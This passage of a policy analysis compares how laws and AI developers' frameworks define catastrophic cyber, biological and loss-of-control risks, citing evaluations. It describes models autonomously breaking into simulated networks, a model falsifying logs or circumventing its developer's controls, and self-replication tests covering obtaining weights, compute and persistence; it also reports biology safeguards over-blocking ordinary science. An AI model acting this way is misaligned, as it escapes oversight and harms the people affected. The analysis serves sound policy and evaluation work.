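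| The gang used stolen model weights | Yes: the theft led to deaths | Yes, even without deaths | Yes |
| The model escaped its user's control | Yes: people died | Yes, even without deaths | Yes |
| Training used 5 × 10^25 operations | No: not a frontier model | No: not a frontier model | Yes |
| Training used 5 × 10^24 operations | No: not a frontier model | No: not a frontier model | No, unless the Commission has designated the model |

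In California, either theft of the weights or loss of control would be enough to make the developer report the attack, but a higher death toll would not. The attack could kill 500 patients and the developer would still have nothing to report, as long as people were supervising it. This is hard to reconcile with the committee's reasoning about expertise, since a model that lets unskilled criminals carry out an expert attack adds a great deal of marginal risk. The FRONTIER Act's "cyber weapon" clause partly closes this gap.

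SB 1047 would probably have covered the original facts. According to JD Supra's *Proposed California AI Law SB 1047*, the bill's definition of critical harm included $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, even if the model only gave precise instructions.

In the EU, the answer changes if the model falls below the systemic-risk tier. If the developer used the model only internally and never put it on the EU market, the answer is uncertain because it is unclear whether the Act applies to such models.

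### What the numbers settle

The American figures fix how bad a harm must be, but say nothing about how likely. Imagine one model with a 1-in-10 chance each year of contributing to an accident that kills 40 people, and another with a 1-in-10,000 chance of contributing to one that kills 10,000:

- 0.1 × 40 = 4 expected deaths a year
- 0.0001 × 10,000 = 1 expected death a year.

The first model is four times as deadly on average, but its accidents are too small to count as catastrophic. The second poses a catastrophic risk if a 1-in-10,000 chance is "material". The statutes don't specify whether it is, so two careful developers could disagree about whether that risk belongs in a safety framework. A legislature may have good reason to worry more about the second model, because a society can recover from 40 deaths more easily than from 10,000.

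Nobody can apply the figures with certainty until the harm has happened, and sometimes not until months later. Three days into the hospital attack, the developer might know of two deaths and have no reliable estimate of the losses. Investigators would still have to work out which patients died because of the closure and what the model had contributed.

The harm threshold matters most for incident reports, which are supposed to give officials early warning. The Institute for Law & AI points out that three of California's four incident categories require physical harm to have occurred. The fourth, deception, depends on whether the behaviour shows increased catastrophic risk, which the institute thinks developers cannot judge with confidence. It recommends a list of observable events that developers would report whether or not anyone was hurt, including theft of unreleased weights, a model circumventing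 its developer's controls, and an autonomous cyberattack.

Low thresholds could also cause officials to miss an important report among thousands of minor ones, since a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users will have some indirect connection to many deaths. Even so, a report is a small burden compared with a disaster that an earlier warning could have prevented. Observable events are better triggers for reporting than the figures of 50 people and $1 billion, which are better suited to severe measures, such as stopping a model that poses an imminent risk.

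### Who should set the thresholds

The harm figures seem to come more from negotiation than from measurement. New York lowered its figure from 100 people to 50 to match California, and California raised its figure from $500 million in SB 1047 to $1 billion in SB 53. Legislatures wrote these figures, and only they can change them. California's Department of Technology makes yearly recommendations, and the FRONTIER Act includes a power to raise thresholds, but neither covers the harm figures.

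Developers, however, choose their own capability thresholds, so they decide which capabilities could lead to harm on that scale. The American Enterprise Institute defends this general approach, arguing that AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules. But two companies can start from the same definition of catastrophe and set very different thresholds for their models.

Others want agencies to have more power. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let California's Attorney General adjust which developers the law covered, but legislators removed that power in the September 2025 amendments. The Institute for Law & AI wants to let the Office of Emergency Services add new kinds of reportable incident by regulation. New York's regulator already has broad authority to impose extra reporting requirements, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

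It would be sensible for legislatures to set the harm figures, because deciding how many deaths justify state intervention is a political judgement. Agencies could update the list of reportable events, which takes technical knowledge and has to happen faster than most legislatures can act.

California may be moving this way. In September 2026, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules after a series of incidents with rogue AI (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). His Executive Order N-9-26 calls for recommendations on a new definition of critical safety incident that would cover loss of control. In early December, he was planning another order to help agencies implement new AI laws quickly, starting before the laws pass, according to Wolffe's *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules* (2026).

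## How are cyber offence and attacks on infrastructure defined?

Cyber offence means breaking into other people's computer systems to steal from, damage or take control of them. American laws and bills barely describe which AI abilities in this area count as dangerous, and President Trump's June 2026 order leaves that to a classified test. Most of the detailed public definitions come from companies' safety frameworks and the EU's Code of Practice. They differ mainly in which part of an attack they describe.

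### The stages of an attack

An attacker first studies the target for a weakness, such as a software flaw, a leaked password or a badly configured server. If the weakness is a software flaw, the attacker needs an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to make the system do something its owner never intended. The attacker then gets in, gains wider permissions, and moves from machine to machine until reaching something worth stealing, locking or shutting down. Careful attackers also try to avoid detection.

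Thresholds for AI models mostly name three abilities: finding zero-days (software flaws the maker doesn't yet know about), writing working exploits, and running a whole operation without human help. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises companies to work out which stages of an attack hold attackers up and where a model could meaningfully help them.

Completing a whole attack is harder than completing any single step, because every step has to work. If an attack has 32 steps and a model completes each one 95 percent of the time, it finishes the attack about 19 percent of the time (0.95^32). At 99 percent per step, it finishes about 72 percent of the time. Real attackers can retry a failed step, so their success rates would be higher. Still, a modest gain in reliability per step can turn a model that rarely completes an attack into one that usually does.

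### What the thresholds cover

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two cyber thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches the High threshold needs strong safeguards before release. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Both thresholds describe tasks that a tester could ask a model to do.

The EU's definition focuses more on consequences. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes cyber offence by what attackers gain, such as lower barriers to entry or greater impact. Google DeepMind (2025) also defines its critical cyber level by uplift and the resulting harm. The April 2026 update, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), added "tracked capability levels" in some areas.

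Anthropic's 2025 policy set no threshold for cyber operations but listed them as a capability to investigate. The company substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The July version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), includes recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap and risk reports.

| Source | What it covers | Vague terms |
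|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical systems, by significantly lowering barriers or increasing impact | "large-scale", "sophisticated", "significantly" |
| California SB 53 | A cyberattack that a model commits without meaningful human oversight | "meaningful", "cyberattack" |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Help with a "cyber weapon" that is not publicly available | "cyber weapon" |
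| OpenAI, High | Automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or automating the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities" | "reasonably hardened", "operationally relevant" |
| OpenAI, Critical | Developing zero-day exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or carrying out novel attacks on hardened targets from only a high-level goal | "many", "hardened", "critical", "novel" |
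| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Enough uplift in high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | "enough", "high-impact", "severe" |
| Anthropic, 2025 policy | No threshold; investigates whether a model can significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks | "significantly", "sophisticated" |

A hardened system is one whose owner has taken deliberate steps to secure it, but OpenAI's thresholds don't specify which steps count. One tester might call an office network reasonably hardened because it installs updates automatically, while another might call it an easy target because nobody watches it at night. Such judgements can affect which threshold a model reaches, because the High threshold refers to "reasonably hardened" systems and the Critical threshold, at which development has to stop, refers to "hardened" ones.

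OpenAI also bases its thresholds on much greater harm than American legislators do. Its framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A cyberattack that caused $5 billion in damage would be five times California's $1 billion threshold for a catastrophe but still far below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm.

Vaguely worded thresholds are common across the industry. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds used words like "severe" without measurable conditions. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but the state would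 struggle to prove that a developer had ignored a threshold without such conditions.

Companies could fix part of this fairly easily. A framework could list the protections that make a target "hardened", such as up-to-date software, separate network zones and a security team on duty, and state the success rate at which a model crosses the threshold.

### The first model that OpenAI judged Critical

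On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached the Critical cyber threshold, the first model to do so. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100 percent on a public test of writing exploits for known flaws. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra again did far better than the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it broke through the protections of a hardened web browser and a hardened operating system.

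These results are impressive, but it is debatable whether they meet the standard of "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI named two kinds of system. The security company Irregular also tested the model on real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success rose from 14 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63 percent with Astra on easy challenges, and from 17 to 39 percent on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite". A company that wanted to avoid the Critical label could have cited that result to argue that Astra fell short.

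OpenAI took the more cautious reading. It delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks, strengthened its safeguards, and then concluded that they were good enough. The threshold therefore changed what the company did, but OpenAI had written the threshold, judged whether the model met it, and decided when development could continue.

### What tests of Mythos and later models found

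According to Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview found flaws in April 2026, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, ran its own evaluation of the model the same month.

The AI Security Institute used two kinds of test to evaluate Claude Mythos Preview. In a capture-the-flag challenge, a model has to find and exploit a weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a 73 percent success rate on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. These challenges test separate skills, so the institute also built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to carry out a whole attack.

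The first range, The Last Ones, simulates a small, weakly defended company. The institute estimates that its 32 steps would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32. It completed 22 on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system. Later results come from the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* and, for December, its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

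| Range | Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, first version tested | None |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

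Zero Energy is the institute's hardest range. It has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its designers did not plant a route for the model to find. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded in the centre's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

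The result has several limits. The institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, so members of the public would not get the same performance. No security team was watching the network, and Thesis9 reports that a setup error gave the model a head start. In the April tests, too, the models were not penalised for actions that would have set off alarms. Zero Energy is good evidence that a model can now get through a fairly secure network on its own. It is weaker evidence that a model could get through the network of a bank with analysts on duty all night, so it does not show whether the model could defeat what OpenAI calls a "hardened target".

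The institute also tracks the length of tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months. The revision raised the implied yearly growth from a factor of about 2.8 to about 5.9. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Mythos completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, even with a tight limit on how much text it could process, so the test could no longer measure the full extent of its ability.

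The newer version of Mythos Preview doubled the earlier version's success rate on The Last Ones and solved a cyber range that the earlier one could not, but the product name stayed the same. A law that requires testing only when a company launches a new model could leave an improvement of that size untested.

### Infrastructure as a target and as a skill

"Infrastructure" describes the target of an attack, so attacking it does not always take a special ability. Someone who can break into a law firm's network can often break into a water company's office network by similar means. The attacker may not need to tamper with the machinery to cause a shutdown. In May 2021, criminals locked business computers at Colonial Pipeline, which supplies much of the fuel on the US East Coast, and the company shut the pipeline for several days as a precaution.

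Taking control of pumps or circuit breakers requires knowledge of operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. The Cooling Tower test measures this. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* describes it as a seven-step scenario and explains that GPT-5.5 and the first Mythos failed on the ordinary office-network steps, before reaching the control system. Their failures therefore revealed little about their skill with industrial equipment. The newer Mythos got through both the office network and the control system in 3 of 10 attempts, which shows that it can attack at least one simulated plant without defenders. Real plants vary widely, and many have mechanical safety devices that no software can override.

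Legal definitions of critical infrastructure are broad. US federal law covers systems "so vital to the United States" that losing them would have a debilitating effect on security, the national economy or public health. Federal policy has long recognised 16 sectors, including dams, hospitals and commercial buildings. The EU AI Act takes its definition from a 2022 directive on essential services, which covers 11 sectors and includes anything necessary to provide an essential service. A small town's water plant probably meets the European definition because residents depend on it, but it would be harder to argue that losing that one plant would debilitate the United States.

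OpenAI seems to use "critical" in another sense, to describe software that many people and organisations use. Its evidence about "critical systems" concerned a browser and an operating system. A regulator who took the phrase to mean power stations and hospitals would expect quite different tests.

The laws also differ in how they treat infrastructure. California's vetoed SB 1047 included it in the definition of critical harm, whereas SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not mention it. In the EU, it affects how quickly a developer must report an incident. BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives a deadline of two days for disrupted infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

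The European approach makes more sense as a starting point. A law can treat an attack as more serious when it targets infrastructure, which can justify faster reporting or a lower harm threshold. Developers should test skill with industrial equipment separately, since a model could be excellent at breaking into office networks and poor at operating a turbine, or the reverse. They may not have long to prepare these tests. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) includes a warning that the UK faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

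### The same skill for attack and defence

To secure its software, a company has to find the flaws before attackers do. It may also need to write a working exploit to prove that a flaw is serious enough to fix first. The thresholds above include both abilities. A law that banned models able to find unknown flaws would therefore deprive defenders of some of the best tools for removing them.

Running a whole attack without human help has fewer defensive uses, although companies hire specialists to test their networks by breaking into them. A threshold based on this ability would therefore interfere less with defenders. However, a skilled criminal can do a lot of damage with a model below this threshold that only finds flaws and writes exploits.

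Companies have tried to deal with this by controlling who can use the ability. Anthropic restricted Mythos and launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to help secure critical software. OpenAI initially limited Astra's advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, with a wider programme for defenders to follow. For everyone else, it relies on refusals and monitoring. In tests that tried to trick the models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI expects the safeguards to interrupt some legitimate security work.

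Restricting access to a model delays the spread of its cyber abilities, but perhaps not for long. The AI Security Institute found that the best open-weight model it had tested, which anyone can download and run, trailed the leading closed models by 4 to 7 months in cyber ability. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for models released in the first nine months of 2025. GPT-6 Astra was announced in September 2026, so if the current gap holds, an open-weight model could match its cyber ability between January and April 2027, and no company could check who was using that model.

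Defenders may not be able to use the time well. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argues that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders. An attacker needs only one way in and does not care if the attempt crashes a few machines. A hospital has to check that a fix won't break its equipment before installing it, and would be reckless to let an unproven AI system reconfigure its network.

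### Whether capability predicts harm

Some people thought the alarm over Mythos was excessive. One of their arguments, recorded in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), was that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests. If a rival product on the market was about as capable, the danger should have been visible in real attacks.

Software makers issued fixes at record rates, and the Linux kernel project alone patched more than a thousand flaws in one month. Yet by early November, experts had still not observed a matching rise in exploitation, according to Martin (2026) in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

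Danger can grow even when attackers exploit the same share of known flaws each year. If that share were 1 percent and the number of known flaws doubled from 50,000 to 100,000, the number exploited each year would rise from 500 to 1,000. Damage might grow by more or less than that, because one flaw can lead to a single break-in or to thousands.

Later in November, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Investigators found that the attackers combined software meant for security testing with cheap open models or resold access to commercial ones, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). None of the weaknesses they exploited were new, but AI let them work faster, search more thoroughly and spend less. Ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly all the attacks the agency had seen.

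So far, the harm has come from a different ability than the one that caused the most alarm. Mythos and Astra became famous for finding unknown flaws in well-protected software, but criminals used weaker models to find forgotten passwords and missing updates. Even when models from four leading companies reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, most got in by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials.

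A definition based only on uplift per attempt can miss harm that comes from an increase in the number of attempts. Suppose a gang attacks 1,000 organisations a month by hand and gets into 1 percent of them, which makes 10 victims. With an AI system, it attacks 20,000 a month and gets into 0.5 percent, which makes 100 victims. That is ten times as many, even though each attempt is half as likely to succeed.

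OpenAI's High threshold comes closest to describing the danger of many small break-ins, because it covers a model that "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". The part of its Critical threshold about zero-day exploits would not cover this danger. American law mostly doesn't cover it either, because SB 53's single-incident condition can exclude such break-ins. Tests could help by measuring how much it costs to use a model to break into an ordinary, imperfectly maintained network, as well as whether the model can break into the best-protected ones.

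## How is dangerous biological capability defined?

Definitions of dangerous biological capability depend more than cyber definitions on who receives the model's help. In most of them, the model either gives a person with little training enough help to make a known biological agent or helps a skilled team design a new one.

Known and new biological agents pose different dangers. Much of the information about known agents is public, but most people lack the laboratory skill to use it. A model that supplied that skill would increase the number of people who could attempt an attack. Few people could design a new agent, but existing vaccines and tests might not work against it, so the harm from one success could be much greater.

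Anthropic calls its thresholds for these two situations CB-1 and CB-2, for "chemical and biological". Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, which reports the model's abilities and risks, sets out both. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage and deploy it. A model reaches CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute" for the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a novel weapon.

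Neither threshold clearly covers an expert who uses a model to produce a known agent more quickly. Developers do have to deal with trained users. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons development* reports that Anthropic blocked scientists whose use of its models could have supported weapons development.

### What the laws and frameworks cover

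American statutes define dangerous capability by the kind of help a model gives, without distinguishing novices from experts. Company frameworks mostly define it by who could do what with the model.

| Source | Who gets the help | What counts | Compared with what |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Anyone | Expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | Sources other than foundation models |
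| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Anyone | Help with such a weapon, expert-level or not | Sources other than foundation models |
| EU Code of Practice | Malicious actors | Significantly lowering barriers to attacks with these weapons, or increasing their impact | Not specified |
| OpenAI, High (2025) | Novices with a basic technical background | Meaningful help that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 |
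| OpenAI, Critical (2025) | Experts, or nobody | Developing a highly dangerous new threat, or a model completing the whole process without people | Not specified |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Actors with low to medium resources | Enough uplift to add expected harm on a severe scale | Not specified |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with basic technical backgrounds | Significant help with making and deploying a catastrophic weapon | Not specified |
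| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-resourced team | Replacing world-leading specialists in developing a novel weapon | The experts the team would need |

The EU's wording mentions lower barriers and greater impact. Lower barriers let more people attempt an attack, and greater impact could come from a new agent, so the wording seems to include both situations without naming them. Biden's 2023 order mentioned only lower barriers for non-experts, so its biological example could have excluded a model useful only to specialists.

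The laws group biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons together, but not all the companies do. OpenAI's 2025 framework sets thresholds for biological and chemical threats and leaves nuclear and radiological ones as a subject for research. This makes some sense, because a nuclear attacker needs material that governments guard closely and no chatbot can supply. Biological agents can reproduce, so an attacker may need very little to start with.

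### What counts as publicly available

The American exclusion for public information is hard to apply to troubleshooting. Suppose a student sends a model a photograph of dying cells and asks what went wrong. A textbook might list twenty possible causes, and the model picks the right one. A developer could argue that the information was already public in "substantially similar form". A regulator could reply that the student needed the diagnosis, which no book contained.

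The help that novices need with a known agent is largely of this kind, so a strict reading of the exclusion could leave most of it outside the definition. A legislature could avoid the problem by measuring uplift instead of asking whether the information was public. OpenAI's novice threshold works roughly like this. It measures uplift against the tools available in 2021, so the baseline doesn't rise each time a rival releases a better chatbot.

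### Biological design models

General chatbots learn mostly from text and answer in words. Biological design models learn from DNA, RNA or protein sequences and propose new sequences or predict what a sequence will do. Researchers use them to develop medicines. Someone who cannot work in a laboratory would get little from their output, so these models mainly affect whether experts could design something new.

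The 10^23 line for these models in the 2023 order was a thousandth of the order's general line. Biological models are much smaller than chatbots, as Evo 2 shows. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, released this model in February 2025. It has 40 billion parameters and learned from about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA:

6 × (4 × 10^10) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 operations

Evo 2's training compute is 22 times the old biological threshold, but less than a quarter of the EU's general threshold of 10^25 and about 2 percent of the American one of 10^26. A chatbot trained with the same compute would be unremarkable in 2026, so if legislators lowered the general threshold enough to cover Evo 2, they would also cover many ordinary chatbots.

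Even a separate compute threshold for biological models is a poor measure of danger, because a model's abilities depend heavily on its training data. Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect people, animals and plants. Including them would have changed the model's abilities with almost no increase in training compute.

The 2023 order's categories also fit biological models poorly. Its main definition, which *Legal Considerations* reproduces, required a model to be trained on "broad data", have at least tens of billions of parameters and suit a wide range of contexts. A model trained only on DNA arguably fails this definition, yet the temporary threshold of 10^23 operations covered it. That threshold applied only to models trained "primarily" on biological data, which created another gap. If a developer used 5 × 10^25 operations to train a model, including 10^24 on biological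 sequences, the biological part would be ten times the 10^23 threshold. Neither threshold would cover the model, because most of its data would not be biological and its total would be below the other threshold of 10^26.

Nothing has replaced the biological threshold since Trump rescinded the order. California, New York and Illinois regulate general-purpose models, as the FRONTIER Act would. The European Commission's guidelines also use 10^23, as a sign that a model is general-purpose, but the model must also generate language or turn text into images or video, and Evo 2 does neither. The EU AI Act also exempts models built solely for scientific research. So none of these laws requires the developer of a typical biological design model to test for dangerous abilities or report them. The US rules on holding listed pathogens still apply to anyone who works with the organisms, but not to the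 software.

A rule for these models would work better if it were based on training data and tested abilities. Legislators could require testing whenever a developer trains on sequences from pathogens that the government already restricts, regardless of how much compute the training uses. The same tests should cover general models, which are gaining similar abilities. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on an RNA design problem that 57 people, many of them among the best in the field, had also attempted. Another test compared it with specialised protein models.

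### The trial with 153 novices

The best public evidence about novices comes from an experiment in a real laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. The volunteers had 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI, and the other 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous requests removed.

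The tasks modelled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that causes no known disease. Volunteers received safety training and goals, but no protocols or teaching in technique. They chose their own materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who graded the samples did not know which group had produced them.

| Result | Internet only | Internet and AI |
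|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Completed the cell-growing task, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 62.5% | 79.7% |

AI made no significant difference on the main measure. It seems to have helped with growing cells, where the AI group's success rate was 13.5 percentage points higher and its successful volunteers finished about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance among all volunteers, but met it among regular attenders. More people in the AI group also reached each of 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

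The models were weakest where the work needed exact details. In the DNA assembly task, they often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Watching someone handle cells may teach more than reading about it.

The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it, but far fewer people finished. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, so it is better evidence against a large effect than against a moderate one. The trial also left out obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the steps into a single project, all of which a real attacker would have to do.

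The frameworks do not make clear whether this result meets a threshold. A 1.4-fold improvement could count as "significant help", but about 95 percent of the AI group failed. In May 2025, without waiting for such evidence, Anthropic put stronger safeguards on Claude Opus 4, one of the models in the trial, because it could not rule out that the model gave dangerous help.

### Exercises with newer models

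Models have improved a great deal since that summer. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on a virology test that includes images, compared with an average of 0.221 for human experts. On two long planning tasks it scored 0.81 and 0.87, above the 0.80 that the company treats as notable. But the models in the novice trial had also done well on written tests, and Hong and colleagues concluded that such scores may overstate practical help.

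Anthropic also asked experts to develop attack scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 (nothing beyond a simple web search) to 4 (the rare insights of a world-leading expert). Nobody gave it a 4, and the biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields. Two chemists judged it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0.

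Another exercise paired five biologists with people skilled in using AI and gave each team 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two teams had plant-disease specialists and three had general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Seven of nine participants said they could not have done the task without the model.

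This comes uncomfortably close to what CB-2 describes, since the model nearly made up for missing expertise. But five teams are a small sample, and crop disease specialists are not the few world-leading experts the definition refers to. The teams also produced only a written plan. Every team had the model, so the exercise could not measure uplift as the novice trial did.

### How Anthropic applied its thresholds

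Anthropic wrote that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 reaches CB-1. It assumed the model does and applied the matching protections, including filters that check conversations as they happen and security against model theft. It took the same approach three weeks later in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5.

This is a sensible way for a company to handle an uncertain threshold, because being wrong would only lead to some unnecessary filtering. A government would find this harder, because an official who blocked a release on the assumption that a model had crossed a threshold might have to defend that assumption in court.

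The company judged both models below CB-2. For Mythos 5.1, it cited weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch. Reviewers found figures wrong by a factor of ten or more, and doses that were guesses. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and shared several of these weaknesses.

In November, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the evidence in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, and it again came from teams working under a time limit. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Of 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overestimated how new its ideas were.

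Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but criticised how Anthropic reached it. The scores rise with each model, and the company has not said what score would cross the threshold. He doubted that the method would catch a sudden jump in ability before release. The small panels add to this concern, since only three chemists rated Mythos 5.1 and they disagreed sharply. Anthropic also published no independent assessment of whether that model crossed CB-2.

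The CB-2 threshold changed during the year. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier wording concerned assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", while the newer wording requires a model to substitute for a world-leading specialist. Anthropic called this a clarification, but its *Risk Report* (2026) lists it as an "updated threshold". Assisting a team seems easier than replacing its most valuable member. In June, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers, but judged the model to be below CB-2. That decision would have been harder to defend under the earlier wording. Stelling and colleagues had already warned that outsiders cannot easily tell a reasonable update from a weaker commitment unless companies explain their changes.

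So far, the CB-2 decision has had less practical effect than its prominence suggests, because Anthropic restricted dual-use biology on these models anyway. Fable, the public version, blocks such work. Biomedical organisations can apply for Mythos, the same model with looser limits, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The restrictions also hindered ordinary science. Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that in August the company cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85 percent to reduce false alarms, while still barring fields such as virology and toxicology.

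Anthropic could answer much of the criticism by deciding in advance what would count as crossing CB-2. It could set the feasibility score that generalist teams would have to reach, use larger panels, and give some teams the same task without the model. An outside body could then check the result against that standard.

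## How are autonomous replication and loss of control defined?

Autonomous replication and loss of control concern what a model might do without being asked, whereas the cyber and biological thresholds mostly concern what a person could do with a model's help. In autonomous replication, a model copies itself to other computers and keeps itself running without human help. Loss of control is broader and covers any model that acts outside the control of its developer or user, such as one that falsifies its activity logs, even if it never leaves its developer's servers.

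Definitions of autonomous replication and loss of control can describe a capability (what a model can do if it tries), a tendency (what it does when it gets the chance) or an event (what it has already done). Each requires different evidence. Testers measure capability by telling a model to copy itself, and tendency by giving it the opportunity without asking it to. To establish that an event occurred, investigators need to examine logs.

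Even a very small tendency matters when many people use a model. Suppose a model succeeds in 80 percent of its attempts to copy itself, but makes an attempt in only one session in a million. With 10 million sessions a day, the expected number of successful copies is:

10,000,000 × 0.000001 × 0.8 = 8 a day

A model that can copy itself but has no tendency to do so would make copies only if a person told it to. Criminals might well give that instruction, so the capability is dangerous even without the tendency.

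### The parts of replication

A replicating model first needs computers, which it could rent or break into. It then has to copy its weights and the software that lets it act, and start the copy on the new machine. Finally, the copy has to keep running, which could mean paying bills, resuming after restarts and avoiding removal.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as a model deploying a complete, working copy of itself on other machines without human supervision, including its weights, application code and the software needed to run them. Many experiments use a looser standard. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025), agents built on closed models copied only their program and settings, because the model still ran on its developer's servers. The developer can cut off such a copy. If legislators are worried about models that nobody can shut down,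 their definition should require the copy to work without the developer's servers.

Britain's AI Security Institute built the best-known test suite, RepliBench, which has 20 evaluations covering four steps: obtaining weights, obtaining computers, replicating onto them and persisting there. In one task, a model has to pass the identity checks that financial services require. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models had exceeded 60 percent. Models did best at obtaining money and computers, and struggled to install themselves and keep their access. The tasks are simplified, so a high score doesn't show that a model could replicate on the open internet.

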